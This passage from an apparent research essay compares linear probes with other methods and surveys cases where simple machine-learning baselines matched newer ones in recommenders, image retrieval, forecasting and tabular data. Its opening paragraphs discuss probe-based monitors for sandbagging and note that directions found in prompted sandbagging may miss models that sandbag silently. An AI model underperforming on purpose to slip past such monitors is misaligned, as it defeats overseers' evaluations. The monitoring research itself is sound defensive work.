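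A causal test on the original data might not have exposed this. If a model is prompted to sandbag, it may well use its representation of that instruction, so removing the corresponding direction could restore its performance. The direction would then pass the test even if it were absent in a model that sandbags without being prompted to. Developers of such a monitor would learn more by testing it on models that sandbag silently. Hewitt similarly urges safety researchers to rely on strong evaluations and on whatever works best for monitoring.

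Causal evidence is more valuable when nobody can collect realistic examples of the behaviour. A developer then has to judge from artificial examples whether a probe will work on real ones. The probe is more likely to work if its direction affects the behaviour in several settings than if it has only been accurate in one.

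## Simple baselines in other parts of machine learning, 2017 to 2026

Linear probes are one of several simple methods in machine learning that have held up against newer ones. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers reran comparisons in recommender systems, image retrieval, forecasting and tabular data, and found that older or simpler methods did about as well as newer ones, or better. The reasons differed between fields. On tabular data, the simpler method has since lost most of its lead.

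### Weak tuning in recommenders and image retrieval

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommenders presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. A recommender uses people's past choices to predict which films or products a user will want. The researchers could reproduce the results of only seven, even after asking the original authors for missing code and data.

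They compared those seven with simple methods that they had tuned carefully. One recommends items similar to those the user already chose, and calculates the similarity of items i and j as

s = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h)

Here rᵢ records which users chose item i, and h lowers the similarity of items with few users. Suppose two obscure films share their only viewer, while two popular films have 100 viewers each and share 80 of them. With h = 0, the similarities are 1 and 0.8, so the accidental match ranks higher. With h = 10, they are 0.09 and 0.73. One of the neural papers had compared its method, CMN, with a version of this baseline without h.

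The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. The table gives some hit rates, which are the share of tests in which the top five recommendations included an item the user chose.

| Dataset | Neural method | Hit rate | Simple method | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteULike-a | CMN | 0.807 | Graph-based | 0.823 |
| Pinterest | CMN | 0.687 | Graph-based | 0.702 |
| Epinions | CMN | 0.420 | Most popular items | 0.543 |
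| MovieLens | NeuMF | 0.549 | Linear model | 0.559 |

On the Epinions dataset, recommending the same popular items to everyone worked best. The seventh neural method beat the simplest baselines by 10% to 20%, but its lead over a tuned linear model was much smaller and depended on the measure. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural recommenders.

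Later papers also reused weak baselines. Several treated NeuMF as the method to beat, although simple methods outperformed it on Pinterest and a linear model did on MovieLens. Both studies cover methods published by 2018, mostly on small public datasets, so they don't show how recommenders trained on far more data compare with simple methods today.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found similar faults in metric learning, which trains a network to give similar images similar vectors, for example for image search. Most papers in the field propose a new training loss. The contrastive loss, from 2006, is

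[d₁ − m₁]₊ + [m₂ − d₂]₊

where d₁ is the distance between two images of the same kind, d₂ is the distance between two images of different kinds, and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The loss pulls matching images to within m₁ of each other and pushes the others at least m₂ apart.

Many papers reported more than twice the accuracy of this loss. But some used a better pretrained network than the methods they compared against, and most chose their settings on the test data. Many also copied low scores for the old losses from earlier papers. Those scores apparently came from an implementation that used only a small part of each batch of images. Musgrave and colleagues tested every loss with the same network and tuned each one for 50 rounds on separate validation data. The table shows the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour was of the same kind.

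| Training | Birds | Cars | Online products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best loss from 2016 to 2019 | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

The newer losses improved results somewhat on two of the three datasets, but far less than the papers had claimed. All the methods started from the same pretrained network, which already had about 50% accuracy. Using this network and training it further mattered much more than the choice of loss.

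### One linear layer against transformers

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested five transformers designed for long-term forecasts against a single linear layer:

x̂ = Wx

Here x contains the last L values of a series, and x̂ contains the forecasts for the next T. Each forecast is a weighted sum of past values. Earlier papers had compared transformers with methods that forecast one step at a time and feed each forecast back in, which lets errors build up. The linear layer forecasts all T steps at once.

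The best of three linear variants had a lower squared error than the best transformer in all 36 tests, which covered nine datasets with four forecast lengths each. The error was 0.8% to 48% lower, and over 20% lower in 21 of the tests.

The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the linear models received 336 past values and the transformers received 96. Zeng and colleagues defended this by showing that longer inputs didn't help the transformers and often made them less accurate. They also ran the basic linear layer with 96 values on two datasets. On exchange rates, its error was 35% to 43% lower than that of the best transformer. On hourly readings from electrical equipment, its error was 2% to 6% higher. So the linear layer remained competitive with equal inputs, but its complete win in the main comparison was partly due to longer inputs.

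The linear model's success makes sense if long-term forecasts depend mainly on trends and repeating patterns, as the researchers suspected. If an hourly series repeats every day, a weight of 1 on the value 24 hours earlier gives a perfect forecast. If a series follows a straight line, the next value is twice the latest value minus the one before it. More flexible models can improve little on these forecasts and may fit noise.

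Exchange rates were also a poor test of forecasting skill. Repeating the last value beat every transformer by around 45% and nearly matched the linear models at most forecast lengths. Shuffling the past values raised the linear layer's error by 27% but barely changed the errors of three transformers, which had apparently learned almost nothing from the order of the values.

Small models stayed competitive as transformers improved. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) describes a later model, FITS, which applies one linear layer to the frequencies of a time series and matches PatchTST, a stronger transformer, with 10,000 to 50,000 parameters.

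The newer competitors to simple forecasting baselines are models pretrained on large collections of time series, which can forecast new series without retraining (*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, 2025). They consistently beat classical statistical methods on ten datasets in *LiveHouse-TS* (2026). On business-process data, most also beat boosted trees and a baseline that repeats the previous season's values, according to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025).

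Pretrained forecasting models clearly beat classical baselines on many datasets, but it is less clear that they beat small models trained on enough data from the series being forecast. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that even finetuned pretrained models weren't consistently much better than small dedicated ones. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites benchmarks in which pretrained models don't outperform well-tuned specialised ones, and do worse than statistical methods on irregular series.

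### How boosted trees lost their lead

Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, are more complex than linear models, but on tabular data they were long the baseline that neural networks failed to beat. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared the two on 45 datasets, most with about 10,000 training rows. The trees were ahead at every tuning budget, up to roughly 400 rounds per dataset.

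The researchers then altered the data to find out why the trees did better. Smoothing out abrupt changes in the training labels hurt the trees much more than the networks, so the trees had been using irregular patterns that networks have difficulty learning. Irrelevant columns also hurt the networks more. A tree splits on one column at a time, whereas nothing in a standard network's design favors the original columns over mixtures of them.

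By 2025, the lead of boosted trees was shrinking. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, found that newer networks and pretrained models for small tables did about as well as boosted trees, or better. A pretrained table model takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the unlabelled ones in a single pass, without training on that table.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists Elo ratings from October 2026, calculated from how often each method beats the others. Ratings can be compared only within a column.

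| Method | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM, pretrained | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| Causilo, pretrained | 1,780 | 1,329 |
| TabAbax, pretrained | 1,676 | 1,238 |
| LightGBM, tuned boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

A lead of g rating points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)). TabFM, Google's 400-million-parameter model, should therefore beat LightGBM about 89% of the time on TabArena and 67% on BeyondArena. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) presents even stronger models in three sizes, all of which rate more than 300 points above the best tuned trees and networks on TabArena.

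The gap is smaller on BeyondArena because its 142 datasets include more of the cases where trees do well. *Beyond IID* (June 2026), which introduced the benchmark, found that pretrained models won on 50% of the datasets and matched the best other method on another 20%. They did worse than tuned trees and networks on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on grouped data, where the test rows come from groups, such as hospitals, that are absent from the training data. Qu and colleagues' newer models also rank lowest in these two settings, though they lead the benchmark overall.

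Prior Labs reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that its model beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows, but *Beyond IID* found that the same model falls far behind on large tables. Some of the people who built TabPFN-3 also worked on *Beyond IID*, so they had no obvious reason to make the model look bad. Boosted trees no longer lead on small and medium tables with ordinary random splits, and their lead is weakening elsewhere.

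Pretraining made most of the difference. The networks of 2022 were trained from scratch on each table, whereas Qu and colleagues' largest model had already trained on about 138 million artificial tables, each generated from a random network of causes and effects. When Cheng and colleagues improved only the artificial tables, their model's rating on regression tasks (those that predict a number) rose by 228 points. Changing the architecture added 108. For classification, better data added 12 points and the architecture change added 64, so better data isn't the whole explanation.

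### Where linear classifiers lost for good

Trees had already outperformed logistic regression on a table's raw columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues considered this settled by earlier work, and dropped a dataset as too easy if logistic regression came within 5% of both boosted trees and a neural network. The first serious competition to trees came from large pretrained networks, and nobody expected logistic regression on raw columns to become the best method again.

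Trees can learn thresholds and interactions between columns from the data, while a weighted sum of raw columns can't represent them unless someone adds them by hand. Deep networks have a similar but larger advantage on images, where they learn features that a linear classifier can't get from raw pixels. Musgrave and colleagues note that deep networks brought dramatic improvements in nearly every part of computer vision.

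Neural networks replaced linear classifiers for image classification, but the last step of an image network is usually still a linear classifier, applied to learned features. Linear classifiers have also come back for time series. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) uses linear probes on the pretrained model Chronos-2 as one of its classification baselines.

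### Which causes fit linear probes

Early studies often used poorly tuned baselines, which explains some of the wins they reported for SAE probes. It doesn't explain why plain probes kept their lead after researchers tuned both methods carefully.

Small datasets also explain only part of why simple baselines do well. With a few hundred examples, a simple classifier is less likely to overfit than a large neural network, much as trees did better than networks on modestly sized tables. But an SAE probe on 16 features is simple too, and it had no advantage when labels were scarce.

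Easy benchmarks are a better explanation for why linear probes have kept up with newer methods. In Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, the linear probe's score was almost as high as possible. In AxBench, the AUROC of simple word counts was only about 3% below the best method's, so a version of Grinsztajn and colleagues' 5% rule would have excluded that task. Benchmarks for pretrained forecasters can also be too easy. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) found no clear difference between its model and three leading ones on the 97 cases of a popular benchmark. However, an easy benchmark can explain a tie but not why SAE probes often did clearly worse than linear probes.

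The best explanation for those losses is probably that many concepts lie close to a direction in the activations, just as many time series follow trends and cycles. The daily rhythm of electricity use is already in the data, but a concept such as harmful intent isn't a weighted sum of the words in a prompt. A linear probe can read the concept only because the network has already done the difficult part, which is turning those words into suitable activations. A probe on Gemma-2-9B, counted together with its network, is more than 20 times the size of TabFM.

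Newer interpretability tools have limited room to improve on linear probes. Deep networks replaced linear classifiers on images because they supplied better features. A sparse autoencoder has no such advantage over a probe, because both start from the same activations. The closest parallel is metric learning, where the loss functions all used the same pretrained network and performed similarly.

Pretrained table models overtook boosted trees because they had been trained on millions of other tables. A classifier trained on many probing tasks might overtake linear probes in the same way. Activation oracles are a step in this direction, since their training includes several classification datasets.

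A pretrained table model could also take activations directly as input, with one row per example. Qu and colleagues' models rank first on biomedical tables with a median of 546 rows and 12,968 columns, which is roughly the shape of a small probing dataset. The test on 113 datasets didn't include such a model among its five baselines. This approach might not help, because the individual entries of an activation, unlike the columns of most tables, usually have no meaning on their own.
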